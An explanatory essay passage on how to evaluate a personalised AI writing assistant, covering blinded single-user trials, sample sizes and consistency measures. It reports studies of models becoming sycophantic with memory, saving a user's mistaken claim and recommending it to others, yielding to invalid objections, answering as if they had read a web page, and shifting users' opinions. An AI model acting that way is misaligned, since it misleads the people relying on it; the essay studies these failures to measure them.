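Error counts also fall when users stop asking for the things that go wrong. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) came across this possibility in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with a free chatbot. They looked for programming conversations in which people seemed to expect abilities the chatbot didn't have, such as opening a web page or drawing a picture. They then used hashed IP addresses to approximate individual users and checked which ones repeated the mistake.

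Of the 144 users who expected web access, 26 (18%) did so in more than one conversation. None of the 62 who expected pictures or other non-text output did. The chatbot explicitly refused in 63% of the conversations about non-text output but only 25% of those about web access, where it could answer as if it had read the page. Users may have learned from the clearer failure, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that "differential attrition" would produce the same pattern, and the logs don't distinguish the two explanations. People who saw the chatbot fail may have left or taken the task elsewhere, while people who received a convincing fake had a reason to return.

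The analyst's log could mislead in the same way. Suppose 40 of month 1's hard memos were price forecasts, and 30 of those were faulty. The analyst then starts writing price forecasts by hand. Of the other 160 memos, 30 were faulty, a rate of 19%, so 200 memos of those kinds would include about 38 faulty ones. Errors would appear to fall by 38%, although the model has not improved. The evaluator can catch this by asking the analyst to log which memos they wrote without the model, and why.

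### Upgrades to the base model

A personalised model usually runs on a general base model that the provider periodically replaces. If the provider upgraded the analyst's base model in month 4, the fall from 30% to 12% would include the effect of the upgrade. If the new base model has an error rate of 16% on the analyst's requests without personalisation, the upgrade accounts for the fall from 30% to 16%, and personalisation only for the fall from 16% to 12%. That is a 25% reduction, much less than the 60% calculated by comparing with month 1.

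Personalisation might also have helped the old model by a different amount than the new one. To find out, the evaluator would need the error rates of both base models with and without personalisation. Providers withdraw old models, so this is much easier if the evaluator ran the test requests through the old one before the upgrade.

### Borrowing from single-patient trials

All of these problems come from comparing one month with another. A better baseline is what the current model would produce for the same requests without personalisation. Medicine uses a similar design, the N-of-1 trial, to find out what works for one person. The patient alternates between two treatments, often a drug and a placebo, in random order. Ideally, neither the patient nor the doctor knows which is which.

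*A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a trial in which two researchers tested on themselves whether lack of sleep raised their blood sugar. The trial had eight three-day periods. Some began with a night of no more than four hours' sleep, followed by two recovery nights, and the others had three nights of normal sleep. Only one researcher collected enough data. The planned analysis found a small, statistically significant rise (p = 0.023), but it disappeared when the team adjusted the statistical model afterwards (p = 0.66). With so little data from one person, the choice of analysis can determine the result, so the evaluator should choose the analysis in advance.

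For the analyst's model, the trial would go as follows:

1. Choose test requests at random from the analyst's real ones, and keep them out of the model's memory and training. Include the kinds of task that the analyst has stopped giving the model.
2. Set up two versions with the same base model and settings, one with the analyst's personalisation and one without. Stop both from learning during the test.
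3. Decide how many requests to use, when to stop, and how small an improvement would still be worth having.
4. Have both versions draft a memo for every request.
5. Remove names, greetings and anything else that shows which version wrote a draft. Shuffle the drafts, leaving several days between the two for the same request.
6. Have the analyst mark every draft against the written rules, and only then reveal which version wrote it.

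The random choice in the first step matters because people are selective about which tasks they submit. When METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, studied how AI affects software developers' productivity, 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). The study therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helped most. One developer in an earlier trial described the submitted tasks as "sampled from the small end" (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). An analyst who picked the test requests could bias the result in either direction.

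The order of treatments also matters. *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians* (Chatters, Hawksworth et al., 2024) recommends randomising in small blocks. With two treatments, A and B, each block of two contains one of each, so the sequence might be ABBAABAB but never AAAABBBB, where anything that changed over time would affect one treatment more than the other. For the analyst, each request is a block of two drafts, and the personalised draft should come first for half of the requests.

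Hiding which version wrote a memo is hard, because a memo that follows all three rules is probably the personalised one. Drug trials have the same problem when a treatment has obvious effects. The evaluator can ask the analyst to guess which version wrote each memo and explain why. If the reason is usually a favourite phrase or layout, the evaluator should remove it and test again with new requests. If the reason is that the sources have dates, the analyst has noticed the improvement the trial is meant to measure. A colleague who doesn't know the analyst's habits can then apply the same rules as a check.

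### How many requests, and when to stop

The sample size depends on the difference the evaluator hopes to detect. Take the earlier figures of 21% faulty without improvement and 12% with it. If each version drafted memos for different requests, the number needed for each would be:

7.85 × [0.21 × 0.79 + 0.12 × 0.88] / (0.21 − 0.12)² ≈ 263

The value 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The analyst would have to read 526 drafts.

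Having both versions answer every request reduces the work, because it removes differences in difficulty between requests. Suppose only the unpersonalised draft is faulty for 13% of requests, only the personalised one for 4%, and both for 8%. The number of requests needed is then:

7.85 × [(0.13 + 0.04) − (0.13 − 0.04)²] / (0.13 − 0.04)² ≈ 157

That comes to 314 drafts. These percentages are guesses, and a small pilot would improve them. If the true difference were half as large and the two versions disagreed just as often, the analyst would need about 650 requests. At 200 memos a month, that is more than three months' work, so a small improvement for one user may be impossible to confirm.

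Here is how the results might look for 160 requests:

| | Personalised draft faulty | Personalised draft sound |
|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalised draft faulty | 13 | 21 |
| Unpersonalised draft sound | 6 | 120 |

The unpersonalised version produced 34 faulty drafts and the personalised one 19, a reduction of 44%. On 21 requests only the unpersonalised draft was faulty, and on 6 only the personalised draft was. The standard error of the log risk ratio for paired drafts is √((21 + 6) / (34 × 19)) = 0.20, which gives a 95% interval of 17% to 63% for the reduction. Only the 27 requests on which the versions differed are evidence of which is better. If the two were equally good, each of those requests would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 6 would happen about 0.6% of the time.

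The evaluator should also not stop as soon as the result looks good. If there is no real difference, someone who tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level will still find an improvement about 14% of the time. Chatters and colleagues allow an early look in longer trials but advise setting the stopping rule beforehand. *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (2023) proposes statistical methods that remain valid however often someone checks the results, which would suit an analyst who wants regular feedback.

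### Where the comparison with medicine fails

An N-of-1 trial works best when a treatment acts quickly and then wears off. If it doesn't wear off, the first treatment affects the results of the second. *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials*, a simulation study, found that such carryover can increase false positives, especially in N-of-1 designs.

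A model is easier to test than a patient in one respect, because the evaluator can switch personalisation off completely and give both versions the same task from the same starting point. But the analyst has changed too. Daza notes that trials in education often can't reverse a treatment, because it is hard to unlearn a skill. Similarly, after five months the analyst may have learned to attach the survey and ask for ranges. Both versions benefit from these better requests, so the trial doesn't measure what the analyst gained by learning to make them.

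Users' habits can also make the unpersonalised version look worse than it is. An analyst used to a model with memory might type "the usual memo on the March survey", but the version without memory has no record of the usual memo. Its failure shows what the analyst would lose by switching personalisation off today, which may be more than they gained by switching it on.

If the evaluator saved some requests from month 1, when the analyst was still a beginner, and kept them out of the model's memory, both versions of the model can answer them as first written. Comparing the versions on old and new requests separately then shows how much of the difference between them depends on the analyst's new habits.

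A third version is worth testing, with the three rules pasted into the prompt but no stored information about the analyst. If it does as well as the personalised model, the analyst could get the same benefit from three sentences of instructions.

Within the trial, the analyst also carries memories from one draft to the next. Chatters and colleagues warn that patients may remember their earlier answers. An analyst who finds an undated source in one draft will probably look for it in the next draft of the same memo. Leaving several days between the drafts weakens this effect, and randomising their order stops it from consistently favouring one version.

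### Checking what got worse

An error count based on three rules can fall while the memos get worse in ways the rules don't cover. Factual accuracy is the obvious thing to check. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, built a test for this called PERG. They gave 14 models multiple-choice questions with known answers, with and without a user preference in the prompt, such as a wish for concise answers. Their main measure is:

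breakage rate = share of the questions answered correctly without the preference that the model gets wrong with it

The rate was about 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, the best models on this measure, and 26% for the much smaller Mistral 7B.

Breakage counts the answers a model loses but not those it gains. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without a preference, then loses four and gains four others, its breakage rate is 5% but its accuracy hasn't changed. Breakage also counts only questions the model first got right. Some of those answers were lucky, and almost any change to the prompt might lose them. For a 70B Llama model, PERG reports breakage of 5.6% with a relevant preference and 5.5% with an irrelevant one, such as a taste in travel or entertainment. Most of that model's breakage may therefore have come from adding text to the prompt, regardless of what the text was about.

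Some of the lost answers may not have been factual mistakes. Okite and colleagues report that models given a preference were less likely to follow the instruction to name one of the lettered options. They also found that the Llama model's breakage fell to about 1% when one step answered the question without seeing the preference and a second edited the answer to suit the user. The analyst's provider could likewise draft the memo first and apply the three rules afterwards.

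Training a model on one person's preferences can reduce its general ability, a loss that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) call a "personalization tax" in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. They studied reward models, which score other models' replies and are often used to train those models. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, trained it further on individual users' choices, and tested it before and after on a general benchmark, RewardBench. Its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%.

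The large losses appeared on two of the three datasets, both of which used artificial preferences. In one, the simulated users were deliberately given opposite tastes. On the third, where people had chosen between summaries of Reddit posts, scores stayed roughly the same. Those people agreed with each other much more than the users in the other two datasets did, so we can't tell from the study whether artificial data or strong disagreement caused the losses. The findings also don't apply directly to an analyst whose model is personalised only through instructions and memory, since these leave the underlying model unchanged.

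Newer work suggests that such prompt-level personalisation has drawbacks of its own. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a user profile made models more sycophantic and cut their accuracy on standard benchmarks by up to 4.3%. The effect on advice was much larger. The researchers listed the options useful to each user and counted how many the model mentioned. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of them without personal information and 34% with a profile. An analyst could easily miss this, because a memo that leaves out a useful option may still follow all three rules.

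When tested separately, profiles did more harm than retrieved memories on all three of the study's measures. But the researchers wrote the memories so that none helped answer the question, so the test measured the harm memories can do but not their benefits. They also asked models to consider first whether the personal information was relevant. This largely stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from bringing up irrelevant details, but the share of useful options it mentioned rose only from 31% to 39%.

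Evidence is mixed on whether personalisation makes models agree with users' mistakes. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the average rate of sycophantic failures rose from 19% without memory to between 37% and 45% with it. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on difficult questions with known answers. Most were less accurate when the user stated a wrong belief, but personalisation did not consistently make them agree with that belief more often.

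The difference may depend on what the model remembers. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes a case where the stored memory supports the popular claim that Albert Einstein defined insanity as doing the same thing over and over and expecting different results. A memory like that bears directly on the answer, while a user's age or job usually doesn't. The riskiest memories for the analyst may therefore be old conclusions, such as a belief that price rises always drive customers away.

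Checking for these losses in the blinded trial takes little extra work, since both versions have already drafted every memo. A colleague can compare each draft's figures with the survey, and the analyst can note any useful option that is missing. Sun and colleagues' benchmark, PFQABench, scores factual questions separately from questions that depend on the user's history. The analyst should also keep separate scores, because in a single average a fall in undated sources could offset a rise in wrong figures.

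A trial of this size can miss rare harms. If personalisation introduces no wrong figures in 160 memos, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.9% (3 divided by 160, a standard rule for events that never occurred in a sample). At 200 memos a month, personalisation would then introduce wrong figures into nearly four memos that the unpersonalised version would have got right.

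## Measuring consistency, and why a consistent model can be wrong

The blinded trial collects one draft per request from each version, so it can't show whether a model would make the same mistake if the analyst asked again. The model that wrote the 24 faulty memos in month 6 might fail on the same 24 requests every time, perhaps because they all cite a type of source that it never dates. The analyst would then need to add an instruction. But if the model instead has a 12% chance of failing on any request, the analyst could just ask for a second draft.

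Consistency is how far a model treats the same or equivalent cases alike, including over time. People use the word for at least four things, each of which needs its own test: giving the same result when a request is repeated, giving the same result when it is reworded, not repeating an error the user has corrected, and agreeing with the user's past verdicts.

### The same request, repeated

The analyst freezes the model's memory, sends the same request five times in separate conversations, and checks every draft against the three rules. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn results like these into a score. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then:

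outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A request scores 1 if all five drafts are sound, and (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 if four are. It also scores 1 if none are sound, because the result was the same every time. If the analyst's model always fails on the same 24 requests, its consistency score is 1. If it instead has a 12% chance of failing on any request, its score over many runs is about 0.58.

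Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on each task. They turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice where the settings allowed, but results still varied between runs. Consistency improved little over that period, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Some outputs are lists, which can partly match. For these, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, measure "theme churn":

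theme churn = 1 − 2 × (themes in both lists) / (total length of the two lists)

Churn is the share of listed items that don't match between two runs. If two runs each give five reasons why customers left, and three reasons match, the churn is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Bagal and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 three questions about 1,000 pieces of customer feedback, ten times each. The average churn was 0.765, so two lists of five would share only about one theme. Churn fell to 0.104 in a production system that looked up categories it had already assigned to the feedback. The drop is partly a result of reusing those categories, and if they file delivery complaints under price, every run will repeat the mistake. Bagal and colleagues state that they measure stability, not correctness.

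### The same request, reworded

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats rewording as a separate test, because real users paraphrase, reorder their demands and correct themselves halfway through. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on reworded requests by accuracy on the originals, and cap the result at 1. That ratio can miss a lot. Suppose the analyst's model produces 80 sound drafts from 100 requests and 80 from reworded versions of them, but six requests went from sound to faulty and six the other way. The ratio is a perfect 1. A count of individual requests gives a different picture:

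change rate = requests whose verdict changes / all requests = 12/100 = 12%

Only 74 of the 100 requests got a sound draft with both wordings.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in 13 models, most of them now old. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wordings and 52.7% when each question received its most common grade across all wordings. But for 16% of the questions, that grade differed from the grade for the original wording. The highest such share for any model and test was about 23%.

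Chance variation between replies, which also complicated the Arena comparisons, can spoil a rewording test. To measure it, the analyst should also run the original wording twice. If 10% of verdicts change without any rewording, the new wording probably explains little of the 12%.

The two requests may also differ in meaning. Faghih and colleagues filtered their rewordings with two language models, and human checkers agreed that 92% to 98% of the pairs they saw were the same question. For personal requests, the analyst has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. "Why did sales fall in March?" is similar to "What happened to sales in March?", but only the first is a question about a cause, and the analyst has a rule about causes.

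### Corrected errors that stay corrected

A user who corrects an error wants it to stay corrected. The usual measure is pass^k, the share of tasks on which a system succeeds in every one of k encounters. If each encounter is independent and has a 90% chance of success, pass^3 is 0.9³ = 73% and pass^10 is only 35%. To see how well corrections last, divide by the share that worked the first time:

corrections preserved = pass^k / pass^1

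Suppose the analyst has corrected 20 errors. The next time each situation comes up, the model gets 16 right. It gets 12 of those right the second time too, and 10 of them right all three times. Then pass^1 is 80% (16 of 20), pass^3 is 50% (10 of 20), and the model has preserved 62.5% of its corrections (10 of 16).

Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, applied these measures to 185 mistakes that an AI agent had made on three benchmarks. Their method, Self-Direction, has the agent review its failed attempt and write up to 24 short examples of what to do differently. It then trains a small add-on to the model on those examples, leaving the model itself unchanged, and loads the add-on when a similar task fails. The researchers compared this with letting the base agent simply try again. These counts follow from the paper's percentages:

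| | Right at the first encounter | Right at the first two | Right at all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 42 of 185 | 22 (52.4% of 42) | 18 (42.9% of 42) |
| Self-Direction | 52 of 185 | 40 (76.9% of 52) | 35 (67.3% of 52) |

The base agent stored no lesson, yet more than half of its repairs held at the second encounter. Some tasks are easier to get right on a retry, so an evaluator should compare any durability figure with a baseline like this one. Self-Direction's advantage of 24 points is large, but with so few repairs it could plausibly be from about 5 to 44 points. Most of the advantage comes from GAIA, a test of general research tasks, where 20 of 28 repairs lasted through all three encounters, against 7 of 22 for the base agent. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 7 of 13 lasted, against 6 of 12 for the base agent.

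The 67.3% also leaves out the mistakes that Self-Direction never corrected. Self-Direction got only 35 of the original 185 mistakes (18.9%) right all three times. An evaluator who reports only the share of corrections preserved could make a system that corrects very little look dependable.

An agent can also undo a correction within a single task. *SecondChance* (2026) followed agents as they recovered from errors. On one test of tool use, agents corrected an error in 84 assisted runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

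### Corrections that only the user can judge

The tasks Kansal and colleagues used had checkable answers. GAIA compares a short answer with a reference, Terminal-Bench runs hidden tests, and Claw-Eval inspects logs and files with some help from a language model judge. Kansal and colleagues also repeated the same task at each encounter.

The analyst won't ask for the same memo three times, so an encounter has to mean any new memo where the corrected rule applies. The analyst's silence may also mean that they missed an error. Suppose the model repeats an error in 20% of later memos and the analyst notices half of the repeats. The correction will seem to hold 90% of the time, so pass^3, the chance that it holds in three encounters, will look like 73% when it is 51%.

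The analyst's own marking errors, by contrast, make the figure too low. In the re-marking example, each mark had about an 8% chance of being wrong, so even a perfect correction would appear to survive three encounters only 78% of the time (0.92³). The analyst should therefore recheck any memo that seems to show an old error returning.

Failures to meet a user's personal standards may also be harder to fix than factual errors. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), assistants retried replies that had failed users. An automated judge accepted 55% of the new replies when the original problem was a factual error, but only 32% when it was formatting and 33% for wordiness.

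### How memory can bring an error back

A stored lesson can also make an error persist. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called "error reproduction". Suppose the analyst asks for a range on an estimate, and the model stores the rule "every number needs a range". In its next memos, it puts ranges on exact counts from the billing system. When the model later reviews those memos to learn the analyst's habits, it infers the same bad rule, even if the original has been deleted.

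The researchers had agents practise on household, shopping and science tasks in simulated environments, then tested them on new ones. In four comparisons, the agents wrote guidance for each task from records of past work and either stored it for later or threw it away. Throwing it away raised the success rate by 3.3 to 28 points. This is good evidence that stored guidance can do harm, but weaker evidence that the harm comes from repeating errors. In most of the settings studied, rules derived from suspect rules were more often suspect themselves, but the researchers acknowledge that this is only an association. Difficult tasks, for example, could make both the original and the derived rules look bad.

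These results seem to contradict those of Kansal and colleagues, whose agents improved by keeping lessons. A likely explanation is that Self-Direction used a lesson only after the unmodified agent had tried the task and failed, so a bad lesson couldn't spoil a task the agent would have got right without it. That safeguard requires a signal that the attempt failed. The analyst's model gets no such signal before it writes a memo, so it applies its stored rules from the start, even to memos that would have been fine without them.

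Correcting the next reply may not be enough to remove an error. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 144 constructed conversations with memory. The errors could survive in memory after they had disappeared from ordinary replies. Repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, repairing the follow-up questions that had built on it removed 27.5%, and doing both removed 98.3%. The analyst should therefore read the stored notes and ask the model directly about the corrected point.

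### Agreement with past verdicts

An evaluator can hide some of the analyst's old marks, have the model judge the same sentences, and calculate:

agreement = verdicts that match the user's / all verdicts compared

The user's self-agreement limits how high this figure should go, and a higher figure isn't always better. Suppose the analyst has marked 100 sentences, and 8 of the marks were slips that the analyst would reverse on a careful reading. Two models judge the sentences:

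| | Matches with the 92 careful marks | Matches with the 8 slips | Agreement with past marks | Right by the analyst's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 7 | 97% | 91% |
| Model B | 90 | 0 | 90% | 98% |

Model A has learned the slips along with the standard. It has the higher agreement score but makes more mistakes, because a model that matches a slip is wrong about that sentence. Carefully re-marking all 100 sentences would reveal this. Re-marking only the sentences where a model disagreed would miss the slips that the model copied.

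### The same mistake every time

Here are the four combinations of consistent or not and right or wrong, using five drafts of one memo:

| | Right by the analyst's standard | Wrong by the analyst's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | All five drafts date the survey. | All five drafts say the price rise "cost us" customers, with only a survey as evidence. |
| **Not consistent** | The drafts differ in wording and layout, but all five follow the three rules. | One draft leaves out the survey's date, another leaves out a range, and the rest are sound. |

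The top-right cell is the dangerous one, because a mistake can look reliable when the model repeats it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found only a weak relationship between how consistently a model answered a repeated question and whether its majority answer was correct. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

Asking again doesn't help much with this kind of error. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on 81 trivia questions it had already answered wrongly twice. Repeated asking had fixed only three answers by the tenth turn, and starting a fresh chat fixed none. Giving the model the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. Under the analyst's rules, only the analyst can supply the correct answer, so a steady error that the analyst never notices may last indefinitely.

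### Rules applied where they don't belong

A model can also follow a rule so faithfully that it applies the rule to everything. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, gave ten models the stored preferences of invented users, such as a taste for jokes or emojis, and had them write formal messages to people such as tax officials and loan officers. Some of the preferences suited the message and some did not. The benchmark has two measures:

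appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied / all suitable preferences

misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied / all unsuitable preferences

The researchers then tested four of the models again with an instruction to use only the preferences that suited the task:

| Model | Appropriate application | Misapplication | Appropriate application, with instruction | Misapplication, with instruction |
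|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 84.9% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 84.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 86.6% | 21.5% |

All four models applied suitable preferences at almost the same rate, so they would have scored about the same on a test of only those cases. When the preferences were unsuitable, Gemini 3 Pro failed more than twice as often as GPT-5.2. Newer models may do better, and adding one instruction made a big difference even for these models.

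Three of the paper's authors decided which preferences suited which messages, and they kept only the cases where all three agreed. This makes the benchmark clean, but it removes the cases where one person's view would matter most. The analyst would have to supply the labels. Suppose a set of memos contains 40 estimates and 20 exact counts, and the model puts ranges on 36 of the estimates and invents ranges for 12 of the counts. Its appropriate application rate is 90%, but its misapplication rate is 60%.

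Models can also apply a preference too narrowly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models have trouble applying a preference to new situations. In one of its examples, someone who likes cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may also want eco-friendly cleaning supplies. That is a reasonable guess, but a real user might reject it, and then a model that made it would be wrong.

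### Agreement that looks like fit

A model that accepts whatever the analyst says will seem to fit the analyst well. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent saves a user's claim and reads it back in a later chat. In one case, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never correct. The agent saved the user's method of keeping everything as a preference, then recommended it in a decluttering guide for someone else.

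Across 16 models, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it had not. Agents choose what to save, so part of the gap may come from the kinds of claims they saved. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had. Newer models did much better overall. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate was 13% to 15%, depending on the agent software, compared with 53% to 71% for GPT-5.5.

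If the model has saved the analyst's belief that price rises always drive customers away, its later memos will agree with one another and with the analyst, but they will break the rule about causal words.

To test for this, the analyst can raise 30 valid objections and 30 invalid ones, such as a complaint that a correctly dated source has no date. If the model gives way to 28 of the valid objections (93%) and 21 of the invalid ones (70%), only the 23-point difference suggests that it is checking the rules. A model that always gives way would score 100% on the valid objections, but the difference would be zero.

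### When the output should change

Consistency is desirable only between cases that match on everything the user's rules depend on. For example, the analyst wants a range when a memo reads "we estimate 212 cancellations", but a range would be wrong for "the billing system recorded 212 cancellations". The model should treat these sentences differently, even though they share most of their words. It should also change its answer when the evidence changes or the analyst gives a new instruction.

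An evaluator can test this with two sets of paired requests. In the first set, the two requests in each pair differ only in details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the sentences. In the second, they differ in one detail that should change the output, such as whether a figure is an estimate or a record. A model that puts a range on every number would treat both requests in a pair alike, so it would pass every pair in the first set and fail every pair in the second.

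### Which measures to use together

Each of these failures looks good on one measure and bad on another, so an evaluator should report the two together:

| Failure | Measure that looks good | Measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes the same mistake every time | Consistency across repeated runs | Error rate against the written rules |
| Rewording fixes some memos and spoils others | Average error rate for each wording | Share of requests whose verdict changes |
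| The few repairs last, but most errors remain | Corrections preserved | pass^k over all earlier mistakes |
| The model applies a rule too widely | Appropriate application rate | Misapplication rate |
| The model has learned the user's slips | Agreement with past verdicts | Agreement with careful re-marking |
| The model agrees with whatever the user says | Acceptance of valid objections | Acceptance of invalid objections |

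One batch of drafts can provide several of these measures. If the analyst picks 30 requests, words each in two ways and runs each wording three times, the result is 180 drafts, slightly less than a month's usual reading. The analyst can use them to measure the error rate, the consistency across runs and the effect of rewording. If some of the requests involve exact counts, the drafts also show whether the model over-applies the rule about ranges. Corrected errors take longer to test, because the analyst has to wait for the same situations to come up again.

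## When the user's standard changes

While the analyst waits for those situations to come up, their own standard may change, which is called criteria drift. A memo that failed in month 1 may pass in month 6 because the analyst now wants something different. Random inconsistencies in a person's judgments mostly cancel out over many memos, but drift can push verdicts steadily in one direction. In a table of monthly error counts, this looks just like a change in the model.

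### Finding criteria by grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They had built EvalGen, a tool for people who put language models into products. A language model suggests criteria, and the user edits them and grades some outputs with a thumbs up or down. The tool then writes several automatic checks for each criterion and keeps the one that best matches the grades. Nine practitioners tried it for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The sample task was to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets.

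Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants started with a rule that every entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues call this a "catch-22", because people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Psychologists use the term "constructed preferences" for a similar idea, that people often form a preference while answering a question rather than recalling an existing one. If that applies here, the analyst's three rules from month 1 may have been a first attempt at a standard rather than a full record of one.

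A user's standard can change even when their grades stay steady. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because they depended on the outputs people saw, and a new model or prompt could start the process again. Still, criteria probably change fastest early on, and a 40-minute session on someone else's task is weak evidence of how much they would change for an analyst who has applied three rules every day for months.

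### Reactions to particular outputs

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) separated the criteria people write before seeing any output from those they write afterwards. The study recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each participant read a request, such as one for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers and revised or added to their criteria.

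Seeing the answers changed what people asked for. One dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. Other additions copied features the answers already had. Dietitians and teachers had written no criteria about visual layout beforehand, but some began to ask for formatting such as bulleted lists after reading neatly formatted answers.

Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular answers people saw. They compare such a reaction to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data. Their experiment can't settle the question because everyone saw the same three answers to a given request, so there was no comparison group that saw different ones. The instructions also invited people to revise their lists, which may have produced some of the revisions.

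A reaction can also reveal a standard the user already held. The dietitian very likely disapproved of the paleo diet all along and hadn't thought to mention it. Old outputs can help distinguish this from a real change. Suppose the analyst adds a rule in month 4 against opening a memo with a table. If they approved ten memos in month 1 that opened with tables, the standard has changed. If no memo opened with a table before month 4, the analyst may have held the rule all along but had no reason to state it.

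The evaluator can check whether the new rule is too closely fitted to one batch by trying it on memos by a colleague or a different model. If the analyst likes several memos that break the rule, the analyst was probably objecting to something else about the original batch.

### Change that may be learning

People can also get better at judging. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, labelled about 175 more over two weeks, and then relabelled the original 30 from scratch.

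The total number of technique labels fell only from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average people kept just 65% of their original labels for each technique. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would have missed this change. The analyst's error rate could hide drift in the same way if the analyst became stricter about causal words and more relaxed about ranges.

Some of the evidence suggests that people were learning. Psychologists and other experts listed 3.27 consequences of giving in to the influence per dialogue, up from 2.28 the first time, while the number listed by non-experts barely changed. People often replaced a vague label such as "liking" with a more specific one. Language models were also slightly better at spotting the techniques when they learned from the later labels. With 30 examples in the prompt, one model's overlap with the human labels rose from 0.521 to 0.536 on a scale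 from 0 to 1.

That last result is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested the models against the labels that the same people had given the other dialogues. They had held a session to answer questions after the first 30 dialogues. The first labels came before that session, while the final labels and the test labels came after it. The final labels may have matched the test labels better because both followed the same updated standard, whether or not that standard was more accurate.

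People worked faster the second time, at 5.9 minutes per dialogue compared with 6.6, but reported a heavier workload and rated their own performance lower. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that learners become more aware of their mistakes. Fatigue could also explain these self-ratings, although it doesn't easily explain why the experts wrote more.

### Influence from the model

The model may have changed the standard the user judges it by. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts for subjective tasks, some of them with a language model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's. When the researchers scored models against these assisted labels instead of labels from people working alone, some scores were as much as 0.56 higher on a scale from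 0 to 1.

Suggestions don't always have such a strong effect. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) had 18 people mark events in surveillance-style videos and label them, for example as normal or abnormal. Each person did five videos from scratch and five with AI "pre-annotations", which they could edit. With the AI's help, people agreed more closely about when events started and ended, but the variety of their labels barely changed (1.17 compared with 1.18 on a measure of diversity). Participants accepted 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and relabelled half of all the suggested segments.

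That much editing shows people weren't just clicking "accept". But someone can edit a suggestion heavily and still start from its account of what happened, and Gutiérrez and colleagues say they can't rule this out. The study had 18 volunteers from universities, so it could also have missed small shifts in meaning.

Writing experiments show that a model can change what people think as well as what they write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue for one side, and it shifted both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024)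 reports the same pattern in two further experiments with 2,582 people. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift.

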